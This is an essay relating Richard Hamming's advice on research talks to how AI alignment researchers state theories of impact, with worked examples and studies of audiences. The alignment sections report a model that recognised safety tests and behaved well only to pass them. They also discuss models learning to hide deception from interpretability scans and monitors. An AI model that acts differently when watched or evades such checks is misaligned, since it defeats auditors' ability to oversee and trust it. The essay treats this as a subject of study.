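# Hamming's advice on big-picture talks and the stating of theories of impact in AI alignment

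## What Hamming advised about research talks

In a big-picture talk, a researcher first explains what the problem is and why it matters, and only then sketches the work itself. The American mathematician Richard Hamming recommended this order to an audience of industrial scientists in 1986. Some researchers have a similar practice in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, even when the systems are very capable. They state a theory of impact, the chain of steps that should lead from a research result to a better outcome in the world. An interpretability researcher, who explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings, might describe how understanding those workings better would let a company catch a dangerous model before releasing it. The two practices are similar, but Hamming's advice is not known to have influenced the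 alignment researchers' practice.

### The talk of March 1986

Hamming (1915–1998) ran the IBM computing machines at Los Alamos at the end of the Second World War, while physicists there designed the first atomic bomb. In 1946 he joined the mathematics department of Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The Laboratories' staff invented the transistor and founded information theory. Hamming stayed for thirty years, devised the error-correcting codes that carry his name, and won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, in 1968. After leaving the Laboratories, he taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California. Bellcore, short for Bell Communications Research, came out of the 1983 break-up of AT&T's telephone system and did research for the regional phone companies.

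Hamming gave a talk at Bellcore on 7 March 1986 about why so few scientists make lasting contributions when so many have the ability. The overflow audience of about 200 included old colleagues from Bell Labs. James Kaiser of Bellcore had the tape transcribed, then edited the text that now circulates as *You and Your Research* (1986).

Hamming had been collecting material for this advice for forty years. At Los Alamos he saw Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe up close, and he admits that he was envious and wanted to know what made them different from him. At Bell Labs he read biographies and asked colleagues blunt questions about how they had come to do what they did. His advice therefore rests on one man's observations and memories, without any measurement, and he deliberately studied mostly successful people. Hamming (1997), in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, argues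 that it is more efficient to study successes because there are many ways of being wrong and few of being right. The drawback is that a habit common among great scientists may be just as common among forgotten ones. Hamming partly conceded this at Bellcore. He told the audience that great work was worth the struggle, but added that he had never dared to ask people who hadn't done any, and called his sample biased.

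Not all of Hamming's colleagues admired his powers of observation. MacTutor's *Richard Wesley Hamming* reprints a former Bell scientist's complaint that he did "a lot of broadcasting and not a lot of listening." The complaint is anonymous, but it is relevant to his reports of what audiences want.

### Selling the work

Hamming spent most of his fifty-minute talk on luck, the courage and drive to stick with a problem, and which problems deserve the effort. He counted a problem as important only if someone had a workable way to start on it. The passage on presenting results takes up four paragraphs of the transcript, and neither of the two summaries he gave during the talk mentions presentation.

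Hamming said that scientists have to sell their work, a topic he called "very distasteful." Scientists feel they shouldn't have to, because the world ought to be waiting for their results, but he pointed out that everyone is busy with their own work. A result therefore has to be presented well enough that other people will stop what they are doing, look at it, and decide it was good. He asked his listeners to notice that when they read a journal, they stop at some articles and skip others. Their own readers do the same, and an author whose article is skipped gets no credit for it.

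Hamming said that selling in this sense takes clear writing, reasonably formal talks, and informal talks. By informal talks he meant speaking up in a meeting before a decision is made. Some scientists at Bell Labs, whom he called back-room scientists, kept quiet during the discussion and filed a report three weeks after the decision, explaining what everyone should have done.

Hamming said that technical people want to give narrow formal talks, while most of the time the audience wants a broad talk with far more survey and background than the speaker is willing to give. Speakers usually name a topic and go straight into the details of the solution, and few people can follow. He advised them to "paint a general picture to say why it's important" and then slowly sketch the work. He added that many talks contain far too much information, and that speakers drift towards narrow talks because they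 are safe.

Hamming advised speakers to put the technical content second and cut it down to a sketch. People sometimes remember this as advice to talk only about importance, but his sign of success was that more listeners would leave able to say they understood "what Mary has done." A talk that convinced listeners that Mary's field mattered but left them not knowing what she had contributed would have failed his test.

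Hamming's best-known result, on error correction, can illustrate his advice. According to MacTutor, in 1947 he left a Bell Labs computer working on a problem over a weekend. On Monday he found that an error had occurred early in the calculation, and he had nothing to give the colleagues waiting for the answer. He reasoned that if the machine could detect an error, it should also be able to locate it. A speaker following the 1986 advice could start with that lost weekend and the general problem that a large computation needs a huge number of steps without one mistake.

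The talk would then sketch how the code works. An extra binary digit is added to a block so that the digits sum to an even number, and any single wrong digit makes the sum odd. With several such checks, each covering a different selection of positions, the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the wrong digit, which the machine then flips. Loomis and Potter (2002), in *Richard W. Hamming*, a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, report that in a string of fifty digits, six are used for checking and forty-four carry information. Six checks can fail in 64 different patterns, enough to identify any of fifty positions and leave one pattern for "no error"; five checks would give only 32. Hamming's 1950 paper also has a geometrical argument that these codes are the best possible, but that argument is better left out of a talk for a mixed audience.

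Hamming did not really explain in the passage itself why an audience would want so much background, but an answer he gave in the question period does. Scientific knowledge had been doubling about every seventeen years since Newton, he said, and scientists had coped by specialising. Another 340 years at that rate would mean twenty doublings, or roughly a million specialties for each one that existed in 1986. He thought growth would bring itself to a halt long before then. In the meantime, most people need orientation more than further detail, and he expected books that leave out the inessential to outlast those that include everything.

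Hamming had long held this view. In his Turing Award lecture, *One Man's View of Computer Science*, Hamming (1969) remarks that a talk on a small technical point would have been easier and in many respects more satisfying to give. He chose the broad question of what computer science is to warn the field about "getting lost in the details."

Hamming's evidence about talks is somewhat better than his evidence about greatness, because he sat through bad talks as well as good ones and says he studied why people remember some papers and forget most. But he was the only judge of which talks had worked. He kept no record of what anyone else in the room took in, and the grateful listeners who praise Joe and Mary are imaginary. Controlled experiments on context and comprehension are a better guide to what listeners understand.

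### The IBM evenings

The only case Hamming reports at length is his own. In the fifth chapter of his book, he writes that by the 1950s he had found that speaking to large audiences frightened him, although he had taught college classes for years. He had put it more strongly at Bellcore, where he said that giving a speech made him almost physically ill. He concluded that he could not become a great scientist with that handicap, because a scientist has a duty to communicate findings as well as make them. He saw practice as the only cure.

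Soon afterwards IBM asked him for an evening talk. The company ran week-long courses for customers learning to use its machines, with evenings given to a social gathering, a theatre party and a general lecture on computers. Hamming had taken such a course, so he knew he was being asked to give the general lecture. He accepted at once, and decided to make the talk so good that IBM would ask him back and give him more practice. He first thought of speaking on a subject dear to his own heart, then realized that to be invited again he had better give the talk the audience wanted to hear, which he calls "often a very, very different thing." He didn't know exactly what the customers were studying or how able they were. He settled on "The History of Computing to the Year 2000." This was around 1960, so most of the period was still in the future, and Hamming writes that even he wondered what he would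 say.

The first version was a broad talk about three physical limits on computer hardware, which were the size of molecules, the speed of light and the difficulty of removing heat. Hamming illustrated it with coloured transparencies on the effects of quantum mechanics. Afterwards, the IBM host told him that the audience had liked it very much. Hamming replied casually that he would be glad to come into New York and give it again almost any evening, with enough warning. He ended up giving it two or three times a year for many years.

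Hamming got over the worst of his fear of speaking, though he came to think that a speaker should keep a little of it, because a perfectly relaxed speaker puts the audience to sleep. He began listening to every lecture for its style as well as its content. He also practised his jokes on the secretaries.

Repeating the talk also changed his mind about the subject. To keep it current, he had to watch for trends in computing. After giving it a few times, he realised that software, as well as hardware, would limit what computers could do by 2000. "Finally, after a long time," he saw that economics would probably matter most, since people would build the applications that were worth paying for. He introduces the story as an account of how the third, fourth and fifth chapters of the book came about, which cover hardware, software and applications in that order. *History of Computer Applications*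 (Hamming, 2003), a set of his course slides dated five years after his death, tells students to pick issues that will stimulate the speaker as well as the audience, and to use the preparation to keep up to date.

It is hard to say how much of this the talk caused. When Hamming told the IBM story at Bellcore, he said the talk gave him practice, rid him of his fear and let him study what worked on an audience. He mentioned its effect on his own thinking only in the version he published eleven years later. He also said that for years he reserved Friday afternoons for "great thoughts", such as how computers would change science and what part they would play in AT&T. Spending a tenth of his working time on those questions might well have led him to economics without the IBM talk. The host's praise is evidence that people enjoyed the evening, but not of how much they learned or whether the same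 approach would suit a seminar of specialists.

A second story from the 1986 talk is more convincing evidence that presenting research affects how it is done, because it describes a specific change. Hamming was using a digital computer to solve a set of differential equations for the military, a job that the best analog computers had failed at. His method was crude but was producing answers. Then he realized that he would have to file a report and that every analog laboratory would search it for flaws. He decided that his real task was to show beyond question that a digital machine could beat analog machines at their own kind of problem. He worked out a more elegant method with a proper theory behind it and switched the computation to that. The answers were the same, but other people could now use the method, and they did for some years. Expecting hostile readers had made him ask what the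 work was for and change it accordingly.

### How much selling, and what kind

A questioner at Bellcore asked Hamming how he divided his time between reading, writing and research. Hamming answered that in his early days he had believed in spending at least as long on polish and presentation as on the original research, and that he still thought "at least 50% of the time must go for the presentation." He didn't explain the figure or say how he had kept to it, so it is best read as a sign of how seriously he took presentation. It covers papers as well as talks, and some of that time is also research, as the story of the differential equations shows.

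Hamming states the limits of selling most clearly in the book. When he prepared the IBM talk, he asked himself what the audience wanted to hear, but he adds that he asked this as a scientist, who should tell the truth as he sees it, and not as a politician. He says scientists should not give talks merely to entertain, though the talks needn't be dull, and he sees a "fine, but definite, line" between communication and entertainment. In the last chapter he writes that scientists must learn to sell their ideas "not by propaganda, but by force of clear presentation." He also warns that good ideas do not win automatically, and that many have had to wait for someone to rediscover them because they were first presented poorly.

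Readers can easily attribute that sentence about propaganda to the wrong talk. The transcript of Hamming's Bellcore talk contains no warning against propaganda. The University of Texas business school hosts a booklet, *You and Your Research*, with Bellcore and the date 7 March 1986 on its cover, but the text inside is the last chapter of the 1997 book. Hamming gave many lectures under that title, and the record of one, Hamming (1995), in *You and Your Research*, already has the chapter's opening lines almost word for word.

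Hamming gives more useful advice in the same chapter, where he tells researchers to look over finished work and recast it in its most basic form, because it may then apply more widely than they first thought. He rules out giving the work false importance or pretending it is something else. He did accept, though, that a field has to promote itself. In his Turing lecture he had urged computer scientists to stop copying the pure mathematicians' boasts of uselessness, partly because they were "simply poor propaganda" for a field that needed large sums of money. In 1997 he objected to overstatement but offered no way of detecting it. A speaker who announces that a narrow result bears on a large problem may have found its basic form or may be inflating it, and the audience may be unable to tell which.

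## What a theory of impact says that a claim of importance does not

A theory of impact breaks the explanation of why work matters into steps that listeners can check one at a time, so they can more easily tell a sound explanation from an inflated one.

A complete theory of impact has five parts: the harm that the work should help prevent, the result, the people who would use it, the decision or system they would change, and whatever else must be true for that change to happen. The researcher describes the harm in a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. The last part might include, for example, that the method works on larger models or does something that no easier method can. Alignment researchers have no fixed format for a theory of impact, and many call it a "theory of change".

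Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a real case in which all five parts are easy to find. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic audited the model for dangerous or unwanted properties. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. The danger was that a model could pass its audit and then behave differently in use. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, that went with recognising a test. When they subtracted that pattern, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The users were the auditors, who now had a more realistic figure to judge the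 model by. For the figure to be more realistic, the subtraction had to have exposed the misaligned behaviour, not caused it as a side effect, and DeepMind calls checking this a core difficulty.

People can mistake a shorter statement for a theory of impact. "Deceptive AI could be catastrophic, and our work makes AI more honest" is a claim of importance. Listeners learn how much is at stake, but not how the work would affect the outcome. A threat model alone might describe how an AI system learns to behave well only while people are watching, without covering what anyone could do about it. A list of applications, such as "auditing, monitoring and debugging", identifies where someone might use the result, but omits what that person would do differently and what would have to go right.

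### Hamming's test and the Hamming question

Hamming thought a problem was important only if someone had an "attack", his word for a workable way to start on it. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important," he told the Bellcore audience. His examples were time travel, teleportation and antigravity, which he called the three outstanding problems in physics, in a certain sense. Solving any of them would guarantee a Nobel Prize and any sum of money you wanted, yet nobody at Bell Labs worked on them in his time. Hamming did not count them as important, because nobody had an attack.

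Hamming didn't keep strictly to this definition. Shortly afterwards he said that most great scientists have ten to twenty important problems for which they are still looking for an attack, but by his own test those problems would not be important yet. He probably meant problems near enough to a solution that one new idea might provide an attack, because he went on to say that such scientists drop everything else when the idea arrives.

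An attack is a way to get a result, and a theory of impact describes what happens after that. A researcher can have one without the other. They may have a neat puzzle about a small model and an obvious method for solving it, but nobody who would use the answer. Or every AI company might want a perfect lie detector, but nobody knows how to build one. Hamming said little about what happens after the result, perhaps because he worked for a telephone company that was ready to use good results.

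When promotions and a Nobel Prize broke up the physicists' lunch table at Bell Labs, Hamming moved to the chemists' table, where he knew Dave McCall. He began by asking the chemists what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time later he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and they didn't expect it to lead to anything important, and after that they no longer wanted him at their table.

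Some months later McCall met Hamming in a corridor and said that the remark had bothered him all summer. He hadn't changed his research, but he thought that reflecting on the remark had been well worthwhile. A couple of months later McCall became head of his department, and he eventually joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of the others at the table again. He took this as evidence that the question is worth asking, but it is weak evidence. McCall kept the same research, so he can't have succeeded by switching to a more important problem, and someone who thinks about such a remark all summer might have done well anyway.

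The story later spread among the rationalists, an online community that tries to reason more clearly and has ties to many alignment researchers. *The Hamming Question*, a reference post on the community's forum LessWrong, reprints it in full. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, adapted the question to people's own lives. Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher, described a weekend when twelve participants asked each other questions such as what would have stopped her if she had made no major impact on the world in five years. One commenter objected that applying the term to personal lives stretched it too far, and the post's author largely agreed. The author guessed that between ten and fifty people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, were asking the question about research, as Hamming had. Another commenter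 noted that people mean different things by "important". Most academics mean that their field regards a problem as important or that the problem is interesting in itself, while effective altruists mean that solving it would improve the world. Listeners who are told only that a problem is important have to guess which is meant.

Some alignment researchers use Hamming's question to judge projects. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth (2022) tells them to "tackle the Hamming problems" and says that the most common failure is to look for clever ways around the hard parts, such as leaving them to a future AI. Wentworth defines the hard parts as obstacles that researchers keep running into and have no idea how to overcome, so a problem that looks fairly solvable probably isn't one of them. This nearly reverses Hamming's test, since Hamming would not have called a problem important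 if nobody could start on it.

A reader of Wentworth's *Research Hamming Questions* wrote that if the existing approaches to alignment are not reasonable attacks, then Hamming would not think alignment an important problem. Another reader replied that Hamming's scheme doesn't quite fit a field that is still working out its basic concepts. They suggested choosing a task that would be easy for anyone who really understood what was going on and attempting it, mainly to learn from the attempt.

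All these versions of the question concern which work to do. *Research Hamming Questions* asks readers to set a timer for at least two minutes and write down the most important problems in their field, then do the same for other questions, such as what a perfected version of the field would have achieved and where the field lacks a way to measure something. A researcher could answer every question well and still give a talk that nobody followed. The alignment community clearly took the question about choosing problems from Hamming, but his advice about talks barely comes up in these discussions, apart from a commenter's mention of presentation skills in a summary of his career advice.

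### How alignment researchers state their theories

The best-known collection of theories of impact is for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model. Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, had heard many arguments for how this work would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists nineteen of them and took one to three hours to write.

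Several of the nineteen involve checking a model. A company could audit a finished model and release it only if confident that it was safe, look for deception, or step in during training when something seemed to be going wrong. Others involve making human feedback more accurate or building interpretability tools into the training process. Some depend on what other people do. Clear examples of a dangerous model might persuade sceptics or help the field agree to slow down, and regulators could write better rules if they had tools to check compliance. In "microscope AI", people would train a system on a complex task, study how it does the task, and then do it themselves without deploying the system. One entry is a claim of importance rather than a theory of impact: understanding black-box systems is bound to help, so perhaps nobody needs a theory of impact.

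Nanda had a small discussion group rate each theory out of ten. The group rated "force-multiplier on alignment research" highest. According to this theory, seeing why a model gives misaligned answers would speed up other alignment researchers' work. Auditing for deception came second, auditing in general third, and helping rival developers to trust one another last. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously. The top-rated theory is one of the vaguer ones, because its users are alignment researchers but it doesn't specify which harm their faster progress would prevent.

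The group's disagreement about when to use an interpretability tool is more informative than its ranking. Nanda favoured auditing finished models and doubted that a tool could keep working if it was used during training, because training would push the model towards fooling it. A model audited only at the end has had no feedback from the tool, so its activations might reveal deception even if its answers hid it perfectly. Others thought a model that expected a scan might easily learn to avoid incriminating thoughts. They preferred to use the tool throughout training, when it might steer the model away from deception before the model was sophisticated enough to evade it. All of them could have agreed that interpretability was important, but their disagreement about when the tool would work is hard to discuss until someone proposes a particular use.

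Nanda's list inspired an exercise at the Alignment Workshop for AI Researchers in summer 2023. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) gives eleven possible uses and three questions about each. The first question is how much a human needs to understand. Finding out whether a model makes plans probably takes real understanding, while an automated search might find inputs that make it misbehave without anyone knowing why those inputs work.

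The second question is how complete the explanation has to be. A crude method is useful if it finds a dangerous capability, but finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was extremely thorough. The third question is whether the use requires looking inside the model at all. To check a model for the ability to manipulate people, for example, a company could train a copy to be manipulative and measure how well it did. An interpretability researcher with that use in mind has to explain what the activations would add. The organiser suggests that activations may show a problem before it affects behaviour, and that it would be harder for a model to hide something when inspectors can see more of it.

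The question of completeness visibly affected Nanda's later work. By December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind had a much shorter list of theories. It chose them because it sees interpretability as good at producing insights but weak on completeness and precision. The team therefore avoids theories that depend on proving a model safe, and describes its approach as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration." For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, the team wants to establish whether the model was scheming or confused, since the two call for very different responses.

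Yearly surveys of the field condense theories of impact into a line or two. In the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research gives most research agendas a "theory of change". The reviewers say that they are not specialists in most of the work and spent only about two hours on each entry. Some of their lines leave out important parts. According to the entry on finding concepts in a model's activations, researchers could detect deception even when behaviour looks safe and could run cheap monitors on deployed systems, but the entry doesn't identify who would act on an alarm. The entry on adjusting models through feedback on their output, the standard practice at AI companies, is almost entirely a list of things that must be true, including that progress will be smooth and that alignment will prove easier than the relevant capabilities. That list shows more clearly where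 the agenda could fail than many of the more hopeful entries do for theirs.

The most detailed format is the "x-risk sheet", a fifteen-question form for research papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose it in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and fill it out for five papers. Researchers first explain how their work should reduce existential risk, and the instructions encourage them to add what would change their minds. Later, they describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, and say whether the findings are fragile and whether the approach depends on human reliability. Six questions are about whether the work might also make AI more capable and so bring the danger closer, which the five parts of a theory of impact leave out. For one of these, researchers have to argue against themselves by describing a way their work hastens the risk.

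Hendrycks and Mazeika also object to asking every project for a direct link to a specific failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems often have many interacting causes, and that demanding a simple chain excludes work that helps indirectly, by making safety features cheaper or improving an organisation's attitude to safety. Their sheet therefore has separate questions for direct and diffuse effects. The objection counts against a theory of impact that allows only one chain leading to one disaster. But indirect work usually has users, and a researcher who makes a safety feature cheaper can say which developers would adopt it and why they haven't already, even without knowing which accident it would prevent.

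### A worked example

The following example is invented. A team has trained a classifier that reads a language model's activations and tells the model's true statements from its false ones. In tests on equal numbers of each, it caught 94% of the false statements and cleared 94% of the true ones. A speaker who went straight into the details might open like this:

> "We trained a linear classifier on activations from the middle layers of a language model, using 5,000 statements, half true and half false. On new statements, it correctly labeled 94% of the false ones and 94% of the true ones."

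A specialist could follow that, but would not learn what the classifier is for. A speaker who relied on importance alone might say:

> "AI systems will soon be making decisions that affect everyone on Earth. If they deceive us, we could lose control of them for good. Our work is a step towards AI that people can trust."

Nearly any project on honesty in AI could use the same three sentences. An opening with a full theory of impact takes longer:

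> "A company is about to release a new model. If the model lies about what it has done, it could pass every safety test and do serious damage once customers rely on it. Our classifier reads the model's activations and flags false statements. The company's auditors would run it over 10,000 statements from the safety tests, read the ones it flags, and hold back the release if they found lies. That will work only if the classifier works on statements unlike those we trained it on, if it flags lies as well as honest mistakes, if the auditors have time to read every flagged statement, and if the company is willing to delay the release. In our tests it caught 94% of false statements and cleared 94% of true ones."

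A listener can now ask how many of those 10,000 statements are likely to be false. Suppose it is 100. The classifier flags 94 of them, but it also flags 6% of the 9,900 true statements, which makes 594 false alarms. The auditors therefore have 688 flags to read, and only about 14% of them are right. In the team's own tests, the classifier had the same error rates, but 94% of its flags were right because half of the statements were false.

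The planned use also shows the team what to improve. Catching more of the false statements would hardly change the auditors' workload, while clearing more of the true ones would cut it by almost three-quarters:

| Classifier | False statements flagged | True statements flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 94%, clears 94% | 94 | 594 | 14% |
| Catches 99%, clears 94% | 99 | 594 | 14% |
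| Catches 94%, clears 99% | 94 | 99 | 49% |

Whether 14% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If auditors read every flagged statement, the classifier helps them, because about one in seven will be false, compared with one in a hundred statements picked at random. But they may stop reading carefully after a few hundred false alarms, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list alarm fatigue among the risks of operating AI systems. If the company instead blocked every flagged statement automatically, it would block about six true statements for each false one.

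Counting the flags without reading them would be worse still. A perfectly honest model would produce about 600 flags, against 688 for the model with 100 false statements. If the classifier wrongly flagged 7% of true statements in the audit, rather than the 6% it flagged in testing, the honest model would produce 700 flags and look less honest than the other. To tell the two models apart by counting, the team would have to know the classifier's false-alarm rate on unfamiliar material to within a percentage point.

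A careful listener could have raised some of this after the first opening. Anyone who knows statistics, for example, might ask how common false statements are. But the answer depends on where the company uses the classifier, and only the third speaker says where that is.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the classifier detects lies at all. A model can say something false because it is mistaken, and a classifier trained on simple factual errors may have learned nothing about deliberate deception. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Before any audit, the team could test for this by asking colleagues to train a model to lie about a chosen subject, then checking whether the classifier flags those lies but not the model's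 honest mistakes.

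## Whether opening with the purpose helps an audience

The opening with the full theory of impact is about three times as long as the one that goes straight to the classifier, so it has to earn the extra time. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Most listeners cannot follow the details of a piece of research without a frame, meaning some idea of what the details are about.
2. A frame helps more before the details than after them.
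3. The purpose of the work is a good frame.
4. The audience will accept the purpose that alignment researchers give.

Psychologists have tested something close to the first two. The evidence on the others is thinner, and some of it counts against opening with the purpose.

### Frames before and after

In *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972), the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a recording of a short passage about how to wash clothes. The passage never mentions clothes or washing, and describes only arranging things into groups, going somewhere else if facilities are lacking, and not doing too many things at once.

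InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a page for psychology teachers, describes the design. Fifty-two people heard the recording in a single session, with different instructions in their booklets. Eighteen learned the topic before the passage, 17 afterwards, and 17 not at all. Everyone rated how well they had understood the passage, then had five minutes to write down what they remembered. Two judges independently scored each answer against a list of 18 ideas that the researchers had drawn up in advance.

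| When listeners learned the topic | Comprehension rating (out of 7) | Ideas recalled (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | 4.50 | 5.83 |
| After the passage | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Never | 2.29 | 2.82 |

Knowing the topic in advance roughly doubled both scores, but learning it afterwards did not help. The listeners already knew about the activity, as *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory* points out, but they lacked a cue to use that knowledge.

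The same paper has a passage about a man serenading a woman through a loudspeaker, which balloons hold up to her high window. Listeners who first saw a picture of the scene recalled 8.0 of 14 ideas, against 3.6 for those who saw it afterwards or not at all, according to teaching slides from Simon Fraser University. Bransford and Johnson also tested two other groups. One heard the passage twice without the picture and recalled only 3.8 ideas. The other first saw a picture of the same objects in a different arrangement and recalled 4.0. Knowing which objects would come up hardly helped unless listeners could also see how they worked together.

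Bransford and Johnson deliberately made their passages obscure, whereas the speaker at a research talk normally announces the topic in the title. Someone who comes to a talk called "Detecting false statements from a model's activations" already has roughly the same information as the laundry group that did best. The experiment is therefore better evidence for stating the topic, which nearly every speaker does, than for explaining the purpose. A talk also lasts much longer than the recording, and listeners can ask questions. Specialists may already know enough context to follow a talk without being given any.

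Mayer and Bromage (1980), in *Difference recall protocols for technical texts due to advance organizers*, used material closer to a research talk. In two experiments, 108 undergraduates read about a new programming language and received an "advance organizer", a short introduction to the ideas that the details fit into, either before or after the text. Those who had it first remembered more of the concepts and drew more new inferences. Those who had it afterwards remembered more technical details, but also added more material that didn't belong and wrote more vague summaries. A speaker who wants listeners to leave knowing what Mary has done should therefore start with such an introduction. If the speaker is teaching colleagues to reproduce Mary's method, starting this way might make them remember fewer of the technical details.

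A late frame can still be useful. *Time Course of Schema Effects* reports an experiment in which high-school students were asked to take a particular point of view on a story. The instruction substantially affected what they recalled, whether they received it before reading, shortly afterwards or long afterwards. The likely difference is that an ordinary story makes sense without help, so a new point of view can bring back details the reader has already understood. Repeating the purpose at the end of a talk may work in the same way, but it probably won't help if nobody followed the explanation.

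Bransford himself later qualified the case for explaining first. In *A Time for Telling*, Schwartz and Bransford (1998) found that students got more from an explanation of psychological principles when they already knew enough to make distinctions within the subject. By the same reasoning, listeners who have never seen a model behave deceptively may get little from a general statement about deceptive AI. They might need one concrete case first, such as the model that behaved better because it recognised a test.

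### Which purpose makes a good frame

If the laundry listeners had learned only that the procedure helps prevent disease, they would have known why it mattered but not what the piles were.

"Reducing the risk of human extinction" is a weak frame for the invented classifier for the same reason. It doesn't help a listener understand why the team used true and false statements, or why it looked at activations instead of the model's answers. "Auditors need to know when a model is lying" explains both choices and why false alarms matter. A purpose is a good frame when it is close enough to the work to explain the details. The planned use in a theory of impact is usually a purpose of this kind.

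Current writing advice is compatible with this. In his 2025 advice on machine-learning papers, Neel Nanda advises building a paper around one to three specific claims, the evidence for them, and the reason a reader should care about those claims, not just about the field as a whole. But this is an experienced researcher's opinion, as Hamming's was, and it concerns papers, whose readers can skip ahead. A direct test would be to give the same alignment talk to two audiences, stating its purpose at the start for only one of them, and then ask both what the researcher had done.

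### How machine-learning researchers react

Marius Hobbhahn, later the head of the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, mostly doctoral students, while he was a student in Tübingen, Germany. He reached them through talks, private conversations, and a poster inviting questions. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, reports that people were less likely to take him seriously when he began with existential risk. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of controlling a system or seeing how it works.

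Hobbhahn thinks that people who can't picture how AI would cause extinction assume that it wouldn't, and suspect the speaker of wanting attention. He says he reacts the same way when someone claims that fertiliser overuse will end civilisation, because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. If he is right, a good threat model should help by supplying the mechanism. But he found it easier not to mention existential risk unless someone asked.

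His report is one person's impression of his own conversations. He spoke with only a handful of professors, whom he found more dismissive than students. Over the same years he became more senior and more practised, and AI became more capable, so he can't say which change made his later conversations easier. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on.

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, collected ratings from 28 researchers selected at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical material. On a seven-point scale, they rated a piece by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning academic, most informative, followed by Gates's own and then one by Samuel Bowman, another machine-learning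 academic. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Stuart Russell followed at about the same level, and one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith came last. Recurring complaints included a focus on existential risk, an emphasis on fears, and a lack of empirical evidence.

That fits Hobbhahn's experience, but the pieces differed in authorship, length and style as well as in how much they covered extinction. With 28 raters, the pilot study can't separate the effects of these differences.

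Both reports date from 2022, and the subject has since become much more respectable. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (late 2025), the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Some distrust remains, partly for a different reason. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. A speaker can answer that complaint by citing the earlier work, but not by saying more about the stakes.

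Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general. Still, they suggest that a speaker can raise catastrophic risk with such an audience but shouldn't assume that everyone finds it likely.

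Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random: Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they could follow a talk.

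Newcomers may react differently. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin and took audience questions. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

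The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the median estimate was already around 50% before Soares began. Soares also co-wrote the study. The results show that stating the largest stakes directly need not put off newcomers who came to hear about them. A machine-learning seminar might respond differently to the same opening, and ten experts are too few to tell whether it would.

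### Starting with the nearest link

Big-picture talks also depend on the speaker's reputation. One speaker began an abstract talk on the future of AI safety by admitting that such talks require unusual credibility, because listeners may wonder what qualifies the speaker to think about these things. The speaker partly addressed this by passing on ideas from people closer to the work.

Opening with the purpose is harder for a junior researcher. Hamming came from Bell Labs and gave his IBM lectures by invitation, while a second-year doctoral student may be unknown to everyone in the room. But the student probably knows more about their own experiment than anyone else there, so they can state its immediate purpose on their own authority and rely on published work for the larger claims. Hobbhahn found that doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take a blog post seriously but did take a paper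 seriously, even before peer review.

A theory of impact is a chain of steps, so a speaker can start with the step closest to what the audience knows and give the rest later. Machine-learning researchers, for example, already know that a system can do well on a test and badly in use, so a talk on the classifier can start there. After presenting the result, the speaker can explain why this particular failure could be so dangerous. The step closest to the audience's knowledge also tends to be the best way to frame the talk, because it explains more of the details than the other steps do.

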